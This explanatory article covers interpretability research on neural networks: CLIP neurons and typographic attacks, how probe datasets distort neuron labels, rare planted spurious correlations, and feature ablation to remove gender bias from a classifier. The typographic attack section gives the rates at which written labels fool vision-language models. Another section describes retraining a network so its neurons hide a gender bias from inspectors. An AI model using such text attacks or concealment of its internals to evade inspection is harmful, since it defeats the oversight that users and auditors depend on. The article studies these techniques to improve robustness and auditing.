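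A plot like this can also hide most of a category, because, as the researchers note, it shows a neuron's precision but not its recall. Suppose a million images include 1,000 of Trump, and 200 images score above 30 standard deviations, of which 190 (95%) show him. If the other 810 images of him score near zero, among 900,000 other images, they make up 0.09% of the images at that level and are invisible on the plot. The neuron would look almost perfect while missing 81% of the images of Trump.

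The researchers also sampled by category, searching for photographs of 11 people "giving a speech at a microphone" and comparing the neuron's median activation for each person. Trump's was the highest. Because the setting was the same, podiums or microphones are unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers kept only clear photographs of faces, so the comparison doesn't show how the neuron responds to Trump in a crowd or seen from behind.

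### A label that overrides the object

OpenAI's summary of the study, *multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Writing "$$$" on a photograph of a dog should therefore add evidence for "piggy bank". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph scores 10 for "dog" and 1 for "piggy bank", and that the text raises the finance neuron's activation by 8. If the neuron's weight for "piggy bank" is 1.5, that class's score rises to 13 and the model mislabels the photograph. If the weight is 1, the score rises only to 9 and "dog" remains the top class. The examples that activate the neuron make the error plausible, but whether it happens also depends on the weights and the rest of the picture.

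The idea for the test came only partly from the neurons. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and proposed attacks with written text after the discovery that CLIP used text to classify images.

The researchers first stuck wrong labels on household objects, which often changed CLIP's answer. Gizmodo reported that when they stuck a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, with more confidence than it had shown for the unlabelled apple.

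For a larger test, they wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, always in the same positions and font. An attack succeeded if the target class became the top answer and had not been the top answer before. These are four of the results:

| Text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
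| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed only about 7% of the pixels. The classifier labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly when no text was added.

The researchers looked for words that worked, so these rates don't estimate how often an arbitrary word would fool CLIP. They found six of the nine by trying short ImageNet class names, which doesn't require looking at neurons. They found the other three, "trash", "meow" and "$$$", by looking at neurons. None of these is the name of its target class, so a search through class names would have missed them.

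The test is convincing on the main point, because "trash" moved nearly all the answers to one class chosen in advance. Text that merely covered part of the object would not do that. The evidence that the finance neuron causes the piggy-bank errors is weaker, because the researchers changed only the picture, and "$$$" may excite many other neurons too. Switching off the finance neuron and repeating the test would show how much of the effect depends on it.

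Whether "iPod" is a mistake is also debatable. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a caption for an apple with "iPod" written on it could well include the word. The classifier must choose a single class, so choosing "iPod" doesn't show that it failed to detect the apple. A fairer test would specify that the label should name the object in the picture.

### The written-word error in later models

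Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) asked that question in *SCAM*. They photographed 1,162 scenes of an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". They made a second version of each photograph by painting over the word but leaving the note, so any difference in accuracy between the two versions must come from the writing. The researchers asked models that can answer questions which of two things the picture showed, the object or the thing named on the note. For CLIP, they compared the photograph with captions for both.

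| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x4 | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The model from the 2021 study chose the written word for about two thirds of the photographs, making it much less accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Across 99 encoders of this general type, the written word lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. The best models of 2024 and 2025 mostly name the object, but the word still raises GPT-4o's error rate from 0.5% to 3.2% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.7% to 8.9%.

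Both LLaVA models in the table use the same OpenAI image encoder, which by itself scores only 33.9% when the word is visible. The larger language model seems to compensate for much of the encoder's weakness. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made almost no difference. An instruction may work better if it reaches the encoder. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes written instructions and was more robust to a misleading sticker when told to ignore text.

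More recent work supports the view that the text's meaning matters more than its appearance. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edited the misleading text in 600 pictures and tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B. Accuracy averaged 88.9% on the original pictures and 57.1% with the misleading text. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. Some of the meaning edits deleted the text, so the contrast partly reflects having less text to read. In a separate experiment that only swapped words, accuracy came close to its original level when the new word was unrelated to the question or the picture.

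Researchers have also intervened inside the encoders, which the 2021 study did not do to test its labels. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds and suppresses the components that make CLIP sensitive to text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a similar intervention to the encoders of several current vision-language models and reports substantially better answers about pictures with misleading text. This is good causal evidence that part of the error comes from the encoder. However, these interventions target groups of components in a different kind of network from RN50x4, so they don't confirm the role of the finance neuron.

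The evidence for the models of mid-2026 is less direct. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on pictures with two short texts drawn on top of each other. With one exception, the models read the sharply outlined text at least 93% of the time at the higher resolution. They read the softly shaded text at most 1% of the time, compared with 96.3% for people. These models can clearly read, which the written-word error requires, but the pictures contained no mislabelled objects, so the study doesn't show whether a label would make the models misidentify an object.

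### What the error suggests about the training data

A neuron that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" suggests that CLIP's training images often contained words that also appeared in their captions. This is a reasonable guess, but the neuron's responses don't show how often this happened or whether it caused the error. Westerhoff and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing models with the same architecture but different training data.

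One of these models, trained on a large web collection called CommonPool, named the object in 88.7% of the photographs with a visible word. Another, trained only on the CommonPool image-caption pairs that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as most similar, scored 71.2%. With the word painted over, both scored about 98%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter appears to pass the OpenAI model's weakness on to the new model. This may happen because CLIP gives a high similarity score to a picture that contains the words of its caption, so the filter keeps many such pairs.

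The filter may also have produced cleaner data that helps a model learn everything faster, including reading. Some models that had seen far less data lost no accuracy when the word was visible, probably because they could barely read. To separate the two explanations, someone could count how many pictures in each version of CommonPool contain words from their captions, then remove those pictures from the filtered version and train again.

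### Associations with regions and religions

The word that most activates what the researchers call the East Africa neuron is "Ghana", the name of a West African country. The researchers labelled more than 400 images for this neuron and found that flags, country names and other national symbols produced the strongest activations. At medium levels, which are far more common, the neuron responded mostly to people's ethnicity. A reader who saw only the top examples would have had little reason to suspect this. The researchers suggest that a person's appearance is weak evidence about a region but is present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare.

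This suggests that CLIP may wrongly match captions about African countries to photographs of Black people in London or Chicago more often than to comparable photographs of white people there. The study doesn't test this hypothesis.

Another neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Unlike photographs, pictures of single words contain no background that could explain the activation. But a response to the written word "Muslim" doesn't show how the neuron responds to a photograph of a Muslim person.

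A single neuron can also respond to unrelated things. One CLIP neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, presumably because of the spelling and not because web pages associate the two places. The researchers therefore checked the link to terrorism across the whole layer. They recorded all the activations for a picture of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. "Muslims" then had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "terrorist", the highest of any word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, but so would many unrelated words.

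CLIP therefore probably learned an association between Islam and terrorism, and the web data is the obvious source. It is much less certain what that data contained, because news reports about attacks, hateful posts and posts that condemn such hatred could all put the same words together. The number of neurons for a subject is also a poor guide to how much of the data was about it. Every CLIP model the researchers examined has a neuron for Australia, but some have none for the United Kingdom, and the researchers don't think the amount of data fully explains this. OpenAI also reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, yet its researchers found no neuron for the city.

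The associations could affect decisions if someone used CLIP to sort photographs of people. Goh and colleagues warn about this, but add that a neuron for a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily make a network prejudiced. A neuron that detects hate speech, for instance, might help match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. OpenAI expects the biases to remain in systems built on CLIP, which is plausible, but gives no error rates.

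The study's analysis of emotion words comes closest to measuring an effect on CLIP's output. The researchers estimated which image neurons contribute most to matching a picture with a phrase such as "I feel pressured". A neuron for Asian culture contributed to "pressured" and one for overweight people to "confident". To check these estimates, they artificially raised the activation of each emotion's top neuron on a blank image, which improved the match with the emotion word. The check confirms that those neurons can influence the output, but it covered only one neuron per emotion and used no photographs of people. A direct test would compare how often CLIP chooses "pressured" for photographs of Asian and white people with the same expression in similar settings.

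## The same BERT neuron read on different datasets

OpenAI's researchers could read CLIP's neurons on images that matched its training data. Researchers without access to a model's training data have to probe the model with another dataset. The choice of dataset can change what a neuron appears to detect, and a convincing pattern in the neuron's top examples may come more from the probe dataset than from the model. Researchers can also miss a pattern that the model did learn if the probe dataset contains few or no examples of it.

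### One neuron with several meanings

BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, one per neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, starts in the usual way, by looking for what a neuron's top sentences have in common. The researchers did this for the same neurons on four datasets: questions from the website Quora, a question-answering dataset called QNLI, Wikipedia, and a collection of books. Google had trained BERT on text of the last two kinds.

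The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear pattern on three of the datasets, but the pattern was different on each. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have had a simple description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it. On average, the neurons had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

This happens partly because any ordinary dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 × quantity + 3 × farewell, where quantity and farewell each range from 0 to 1. A cookbook contains no farewells, so its top sentences will all resemble "Add 200 grams of flour", with an activation of 3. In a collection of love letters that never mention quantities, the top sentences will be farewells, also with an activation of 3. A reader of either list could describe it correctly, but someone who had seen only the cookbook list would wrongly predict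 that love letters hardly activate the neuron.

The researchers also point to the geometry of BERT's internal space, where sentences with similar content tend to lie close together. Each sentence's coordinates in this space are its neuron activations, so two sentences' activations on one neuron can't differ by more than the distance between the sentences. Suppose a sentence about ferry timetables has an activation of 9, and 40 other sentences about ferries lie within a distance of 1 from it. All 40 must have activations of at least 8. If no other sentence in the dataset reaches 8, the top 41 will all be about ferries, even if the neuron has no special role in representing ferries.

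The same argument applies to any direction in the space, and the annotation results fit it well. Annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, which are mixtures of all the neurons with randomly chosen weights. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the model.

People can also see patterns that aren't there, and the annotators reported a pattern in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Imagined patterns probably explain little of the illusion. If people notice every real pattern and imagine one in 14% of the sets that have none, about 77% of the neurons must have had a real pattern to produce the observed 80%. The sentences did have something in common, but it was a mistake to assume that the same pattern would describe the neuron on other text.

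Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several datasets. This would quickly expose the cookbook reader's mistake, but agreement between four datasets doesn't guarantee that the description will hold on a fifth. A description that fails on other datasets can still be useful. If people use the model only on recipes, "quantities" may be all they need to know about the neuron.

A pattern may even appear without any learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained language models with copies whose weights were random. In many settings, automatic descriptions of SAE features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. One likely reason is that a random network still converts the same word into the same numbers, so a feature can pick out that word even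 if the network has learned nothing about it. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones. This can show that readable patterns are common without training, but it can't show which patterns a trained model learned.

### A hockey arena explained by toys and roads

The same problem affects image classifiers. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with the probe dataset ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets label the objects in each picture.

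They first fitted a simple formula that predicts the classifier's answer from the objects present, with a penalty for using many of them. On ADE20k, the main objects for the class "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. On Pascal, the main objects for the same class and the same classifier were "plaything" and "road". Someone who had only the Pascal explanation might suspect that the training set was biased, with many pictures of hockey arenas with toys in them.

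"Cornfield" shows how this can happen. The Pascal explanation includes dogs, but the ADE20k one doesn't. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images, or about 1,200, but in only 0.5% of ADE20k's, or about 100. The researchers used 60% of each dataset to fit the formula, so the ADE20k fit included only about 60 images with dogs. Because every extra object adds a penalty, the formula will rarely include one with so few examples, regardless of how dogs affect the classifier. It also can't include an object that the dataset doesn't label.

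The researchers then used a method called NetDissect to label individual neurons. For each neuron, it looks for the object whose labelled area best matches the area where the neuron is highly active. The score is the intersection over union of the two areas. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. These are some of the examples they give:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (score) | Label from Pascal (score) |
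|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

Most of these scores are low. A score of 0.069, for example, is an overlap of only about 7%. With matches this weak, a modest change in the images could easily put a different label first.

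Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this explanation for neurons whose labels differ between datasets, but found that the label from one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's 0.04 cutoff for a match on the other. A low score doesn't rule this out, because the score also depends on how common the object is in the dataset. Suppose a neuron is highly active on 1,000 equal-sized patches of a dataset and responds to every horse. If the dataset has 20 patches of horse, "horse" scores 20/1,000, or 0.02. If it has 300, the score is 0.3. A better test would use similar numbers of horse and pool table photographs.

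A third method represents each object as a direction in the classifier's internal space, found by separating images with the object from images without it. For 32 objects, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, or about 85 degrees apart. Both directions usually separated the images in their own dataset reasonably well, so a good fit on one dataset didn't indicate that the other would produce a similar direction.

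Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly suggest using a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but people often choose a probe dataset for its object labels, which most training sets lack. A close match can also make failures harder to predict. If nearly every duck in the training set is on water, nearly every duck in a matching probe dataset will be too. A reader would need the matching data to see the bias and additional photographs of ducks on land to find out whether it matters.

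### Descriptions scored on different text

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much the choice of data affects the scores of automatic descriptions. The researchers took SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored descriptions of the same features on four text collections: the Pile and C4 (both mostly general web text), Wikipedia, and computer code. In separate experiments, they changed the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description, its wording, and the type of autoencoder.

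The data affected description scores far more than the type of autoencoder did. On the usual test, which measures how well a description distinguishes activating text from other text, the choice of collection accounted for 50% of the variance in Apertus-8B's scores and the type of autoencoder for 11%. For a score that measures how well a model can predict the activation on each word, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia-160M and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. For a score that measures whether the strongest activations all fit the description, the draw accounted for 67% and 62% of the variance in the two models. These shares are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of choices.

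Each draw consisted of ten passages from the same 100 top examples, so none included passages from the rest of the feature's dataset distribution. Even with such similar draws, on three of the four scores the ten best-described features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. If 250 features received random scores, two such lists would share 0.4 features on average.

A feature can score differently on two collections without either score being wrong, because it may have a specialised role in one kind of text. The top ten features on the Pile and the top ten on C4 overlapped even less than chance would predict, and a specialised role is a less convincing explanation there because the two collections are similar. The collection also determines which features a reader can study. Of 258 Pythia-160M features active in the Pile sample, only 215 were active in the Wikipedia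 sample.

These results concern the scores more than the descriptions, which stayed similar across conditions, so they don't show that a feature's meaning changed between draws. But someone who checks for bias only in the few features with the highest-scoring descriptions may be choosing those features largely by luck. The researchers suggest repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting how well the results agree. Agreement would show that a description's score is stable, but the score could still be misleading.

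*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies a similar idea to neurons. It uses the bootstrap, which creates new versions of a dataset by randomly drawing items from it, with repeats allowed. Relabelling the neuron on each version shows how often the label changes. The method then gives a set of possible concepts instead of one, with a statistical guarantee about how likely the set is to include the right concept. This is a good remedy for labels that depend on a few images, but it can't replace a second dataset, because resampling Pascal only produces images already in Pascal.

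### Five images among 50,000

A neuron's dataset distribution can also miss a pattern that the model has learned. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, planted such patterns in three standard small-image datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training examples. They chose a class, such as the digit zero, and added a pattern to a few of its training images. Some patterns were small marks, such as a square in the corner, and others were faint or strong noise across the whole image.

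After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how many received a clearly higher probability for the chosen class, which for ten-class datasets meant a rise of more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, this count was significantly higher after only one to three planted examples, in all three datasets and for both classes tested. The networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small marks.

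Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% whatever the pattern and the number of planted examples, so it was almost no help in detecting the problem. Adding some of the patterns to test images from other classes lowered accuracy even in networks that had not been trained on them, because strong noise makes any picture harder to recognise. Only a further fall is evidence of a learned association, and this began at around 10 to 100 planted examples, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set.

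The researchers also tried natural backgrounds. They removed every photograph with a given setting, such as autumn, from a training set with 60 classes, then put back ten that all showed the same class, such as aeroplanes. They checked how often the network gave that label to other objects in autumn scenes. The ten photographs had a significant effect in five of nine trials. Although autumn was very rare in the training set, every autumn photograph in it showed an aeroplane. The experiment doesn't show that ten such photographs would matter if the set also contained hundreds of autumn photographs of other objects.

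Random sampling is very unlikely to reveal a pattern this rare. If five images out of 50,000 carry it, each has a 1% chance of being in a random sample of 500. The chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Larger samples help slowly:

| Images in the random sample | Chance of at least one with the pattern |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5% |
| 6,500 | 50% |
| 22,500 | 95% |

Seeing one wouldn't help much either, since a single zero with a square in its corner looks like an accident. A sample of 500 has only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing two or more. Random samples work much better for common patterns. In *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2024) applied three interpretation methods to parts of ImageNet and found that random subsets did about as well as carefully selected ones.

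Top examples can reveal a rare pattern if someone runs the whole training set through the network and the pattern pushes its images close to the top for some neuron. Suppose the chosen class has 5,000 ordinary images whose logits follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. If the pattern adds 3, a typical image with the pattern has a logit of 11, and only about seven ordinary images score higher. A reader looking at the top 20 then has a good chance of seeing several images with the same odd square. If the pattern adds only 1, about 800 ordinary images score higher than a typical image with the pattern, and the top examples look ordinary. The network may still have learned an association strong enough to change its answer on a borderline image.

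Sorting only a random sample loses this advantage, because the top ten of 500 randomly chosen images can't include a pattern that none of the 500 contains.

Yang and colleagues tested ways to weaken rare associations during training. Penalising large weights and adding random noise to the images both helped without much loss of accuracy when applied at the right strength, but neither completely stopped the networks from learning the associations. Other common remedies, such as balancing the groups in the training set, require someone to know what the spurious feature is. Differentially private training limits how much any one example, or a small group of them, can affect the model. This can provably prevent the model from learning rare associations, but it may lower accuracy significantly.

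### When the pattern is absent

If a probe dataset doesn't contain the pattern, no sampling rule will show it. This can easily happen when people read neurons on a clean test set. For example, Yang and colleagues planted their squares only in training images, so an unmodified test set contains none. Even if a neuron responds strongly to the square, its dataset distribution could contain only ordinary digits at every level.

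Yang and colleagues mention a case from earlier research in which a classifier's training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair with a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background. Sorting photographs would not reveal this unless some of them had pink backgrounds.

One remedy is to read the neurons on the training data, which requires access to that data. Another is to create inputs that no dataset contains. A synthetic image that excites a neuron might include the square, but the optimiser that creates the image can miss the square if another pattern excites the neuron more.

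In a very simple network, the weights themselves can show where the pattern is. Yang and colleagues plotted the largest weight attached to each pixel in a network that classifies digits. With no planted examples, the pixels in the top left corner had very low weights. These weights grew as the number of planted examples rose to 10, 100 and 2,000, so the plot shows where the pattern was without needing an example of it. This works because each first-layer weight belongs to a particular pixel, so it would not work in an image network that applies the same weights to every patch.

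### Examples that someone has altered

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, asked whether a model's owner could deliberately mislead someone reading its neurons by changing their top examples while keeping the model's behaviour. They retrained existing ImageNet classifiers to give nearly the same answers as before but have different top images for their neurons.

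It worked quite well. For the neurons the researchers display from one layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, new images replaced all the original top images and usually showed unrelated objects. Accuracy was 56.2%, less than half a percentage point below the original. In another version, photographs of goldfish took most or all of the top places for many neurons. The researchers found little sign that the original behaviour had moved to other neurons in the layer.

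They then tried to hide a bias by retraining the network so that neurons related to people responded more similarly to photographs of men and women. Afterwards, fewer neurons had top images dominated by one gender, so the network looked fairer, but its answers hardly changed. The gap between how often it recognised male and female baseball players fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points. The test set had only about 3,500 photographs across all kinds of people, so figures for a single class are imprecise, but a large gap clearly remained.

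Looking beyond the top examples might expose some of these changes. One neuron's top images had become mostly goldfish, but its overall ranking of photographs was still similar to the original (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order), so its weaker activations could still have shown what it originally detected. This probably wouldn't work for the hidden gender bias, because there the retraining changed the neurons' whole distributions, not just their top examples.

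Synthetic images are another possible check. They stayed largely the same while the top photographs changed, and one still looked like a cat when most of the top photographs were goldfish. A mismatch like this would be a reason for suspicion. But the researchers hadn't tried to change the synthetic images, which they warn may be no harder to manipulate, and they leave defences to future work.

The better safeguard against a hidden bias is to compare the model's error rates for men and women. This requires photographs labelled by gender, which the researchers assume the person inspecting the neurons doesn't have. That person must also think to check gender, even though the neurons no longer show any sign that it matters.

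## A profession classifier that uses gender

Retraining on selected photographs helped the CelebA classifier because its training set contained 1,387 blond men to select from. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, where the training set had no such counterexamples. They trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then removed most of its dependence on gender by reading examples of the SAE features it used and switching off the ones that seemed irrelevant to profession.

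### What a feature page shows

For each word, an SAE rewrites a layer's list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of its features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is that feature's activation on the word, and b is a constant. Training minimises both the error and the total size of the activations, so most activations are zero on any one word. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, each with 64 times as many features as x has numbers. The error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in x.

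A feature page is a text version of the displays described earlier. It shows passages from a probe dataset, with darker shading on the words where the feature is more active. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such pages, has one for a feature in the language model GPT-2 Small that was automatically labeled "instances of the word 'curve' being mentioned". The feature is active on 0.008% of words, which would be about 250 of the 3.1 million in the page's probe dataset. The page also lists words that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "curves", "curve" and, probably because of "curveballs", "balls". The label doesn't cover this effect.

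A page that shows several activation levels needs a rule for choosing passages. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) divides a feature's activations into 20 bins and picks 100 examples, weighting each activation by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin's total weight is therefore n × 1/n^0.9 = n^0.1. A bin with 1,000 times as many activations as another supplies only about twice as many examples, so the rare strong activations stay visible.

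The shading shows where a feature is active, but the cause may be elsewhere in the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature that responds to references to something already mentioned. In a biography, such a feature might be active on the second "Dr Lopez" but not the first, because the earlier mention causes the activation. To show the cause, they estimate how much each earlier word contributed and hide the words that contributed little.

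### Reading 67 features

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of only male professors and female nurses. They tested it on equal numbers of biographies of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Their classifier averages Pythia-70M's activations over all the words in a biography and computes a weighted sum of the averages. Nothing in the training set discourages it from using gender, because gender gives the right answer every time. There are also no counter-spurious examples to find among its errors or near its decision boundary. The researchers' method, called SHIFT, works as follows:

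1. **Find the features that matter.** Estimate how much the classifier's error on the training biographies would change if each SAE feature were zero.

2. **Read their examples.** Decide whether each feature is relevant to the task.

3. **Ablate the irrelevant ones.** Set their activations to zero whenever the classifier runs.

4. **Retrain, if necessary.** Refit the weighted sum on the same training biographies, with the ablated features still switched off.

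Step 1 uses attribution because ablating every feature separately would take too long. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on some word, and a small increase in that activation lowers the classifier's error at a rate of 0.1 per unit. Setting the activation to zero should then raise the error by about 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The rate may change as the activation falls to zero, so the researchers measured it at ten points along the way. They found 67 features whose estimated effect exceeded their threshold.

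The researchers themselves examined the passages that activated each feature most and the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-associated words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely to come next. The 12 features they kept included one for nursing words such as "RN" and one for passages about science and academia.

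The researchers took the passages from the Pile, the large text collection on which they had also trained the SAEs, rather than from the biographies. This was sensible because the Pile contains women in many roles besides nursing. In the classifier's training set, every "she" refers to a nurse, so top examples from it could not have shown whether a feature responded to women or to nursing. But the researchers relied on strong activations in the Pile, so they could have missed a different meaning at weaker ones.

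They also tried to apply the method to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. In a separate survey, machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety rated how interpretable various units were on a scale from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects on this classifier averaged 81.5, while the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. Other people might find both harder to interpret.

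### Accuracy before and after ablation

The researchers compared SHIFT with four alternatives:

- **Concept bottleneck:** a classifier that sees only how similar a biography is to each of 20 chosen keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure".
- **Neurons chosen with labels:** the original classifier without the 55 neurons that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced data.
- **Features chosen with labels:** the same, but with 55 of the 67 SAE features.
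- **Balanced training:** a classifier trained on all four groups.

The last three use labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses, which SHIFT does not use. The table shows accuracy on the balanced data. For gender accuracy, a prediction of "professor" counts as guessing "man" and a prediction of "nurse" counts as guessing "woman", so the ideal value is 50%.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Female professors and male nurses (calculated) |
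|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 52.3% |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| Balanced training | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

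The last column follows from the first two. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. With groups of equal size, profession accuracy is (a + b)/2. Gender accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, because labeling a female professor a nurse counts as getting her gender right. Adding the two gives a + 1/2, so the original classifier's accuracy was 61.9% + 87.4% − 50% = 99.3% on the kinds of people it had trained on (a) and 24.5% on the others (b).

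Ablation alone raised accuracy on those others from 24.5% to 84.5%. Choosing features by reading their examples gave the same profession accuracy as choosing them with labels, which suggests that the researchers' judgements were mostly right. SHIFT also did better on the worst group, but that comparison is doubtful because the figures for choosing with labels may be inconsistent. If all four groups are the same size, the other two figures imply a worst-group accuracy of at least 68.4%, but the reported figure is 62.9%.

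Retraining raised profession accuracy to that of a classifier trained on balanced data, even though gender still predicted profession perfectly in the retraining data. The ablated features had carried most of the gender information, so the classifier could no longer learn much from gender.

The neuron result is weaker evidence that SAE features are the better unit, because the researchers set neurons to their average value but features to zero, and because 55 neurons may be too few. Still, someone without labels could not have chosen those neurons.

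### What ablation can and cannot show

An attribution score estimates a feature's effect on the answer, while ablation measures the effect directly because it uses the same text and intervenes only on the chosen features. If the answer changes, it depended on at least one of them. Ablation changed many of the classifier's answers for the biographies in the predicted direction, so the classifier clearly relied on some of the 55 features.

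An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because, as with the duck classifier's water neuron, other units may carry the same information. Suppose the biography classifier answers "nurse" whenever this score is positive:

4 × female pronouns + 4 × female name + 2 × nursing words − 3

The numbers are invented, and each property is 1 if present and 0 if not. Refitting here means changing the constant from −3 to −1.

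| Biography | Original score | Pronouns ablated | Pronouns and name ablated | Both ablated, then refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 7 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Female professor | 5 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Male professor | −3 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

Ablating the pronoun feature changes no answers, because the name alone keeps the female professor's score above zero. But the scores for both women fall by 4, so it is better to record scores as well as answers, and to ablate related features together.

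Ablating both features corrects the answer for the female professor but creates an error for the female nurse. The classifier still recognises nursing words, but its constant of −3 was set when most nurses also got 8 points for being women. Refitting the constant corrects the answers for both male and female nurses, and requires only examples of female nurses and male professors.

Something similar may have happened in the real experiment. The reported accuracies imply that, after ablation, the classifier correctly classified 76% of one counter-spurious group and 93% of the other, although the paper doesn't identify which group was which. Retraining narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 89% and 93%. A drop in accuracy after ablation therefore doesn't always mean that the ablation removed a core feature.

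Ablating a feature also doesn't confirm that its reader interpreted it correctly. If two of the 55 features actually detected hospital vocabulary, the classifier could have lost them and still recognised nurses from the remaining nursing features. Ablating each feature separately and measuring the change in both gender and profession accuracy would help catch such mistakes, but would require labelled counter-spurious examples.

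A feature can also be irrelevant to one task and useful for another. Female-associated words don't help tell a professor from a nurse, but they might help recognise a gynaecologist, whose biography may mention women's health. Marks and colleagues tested only the two professions, so their results don't show how the same ablation would affect a classifier that covers more professions.

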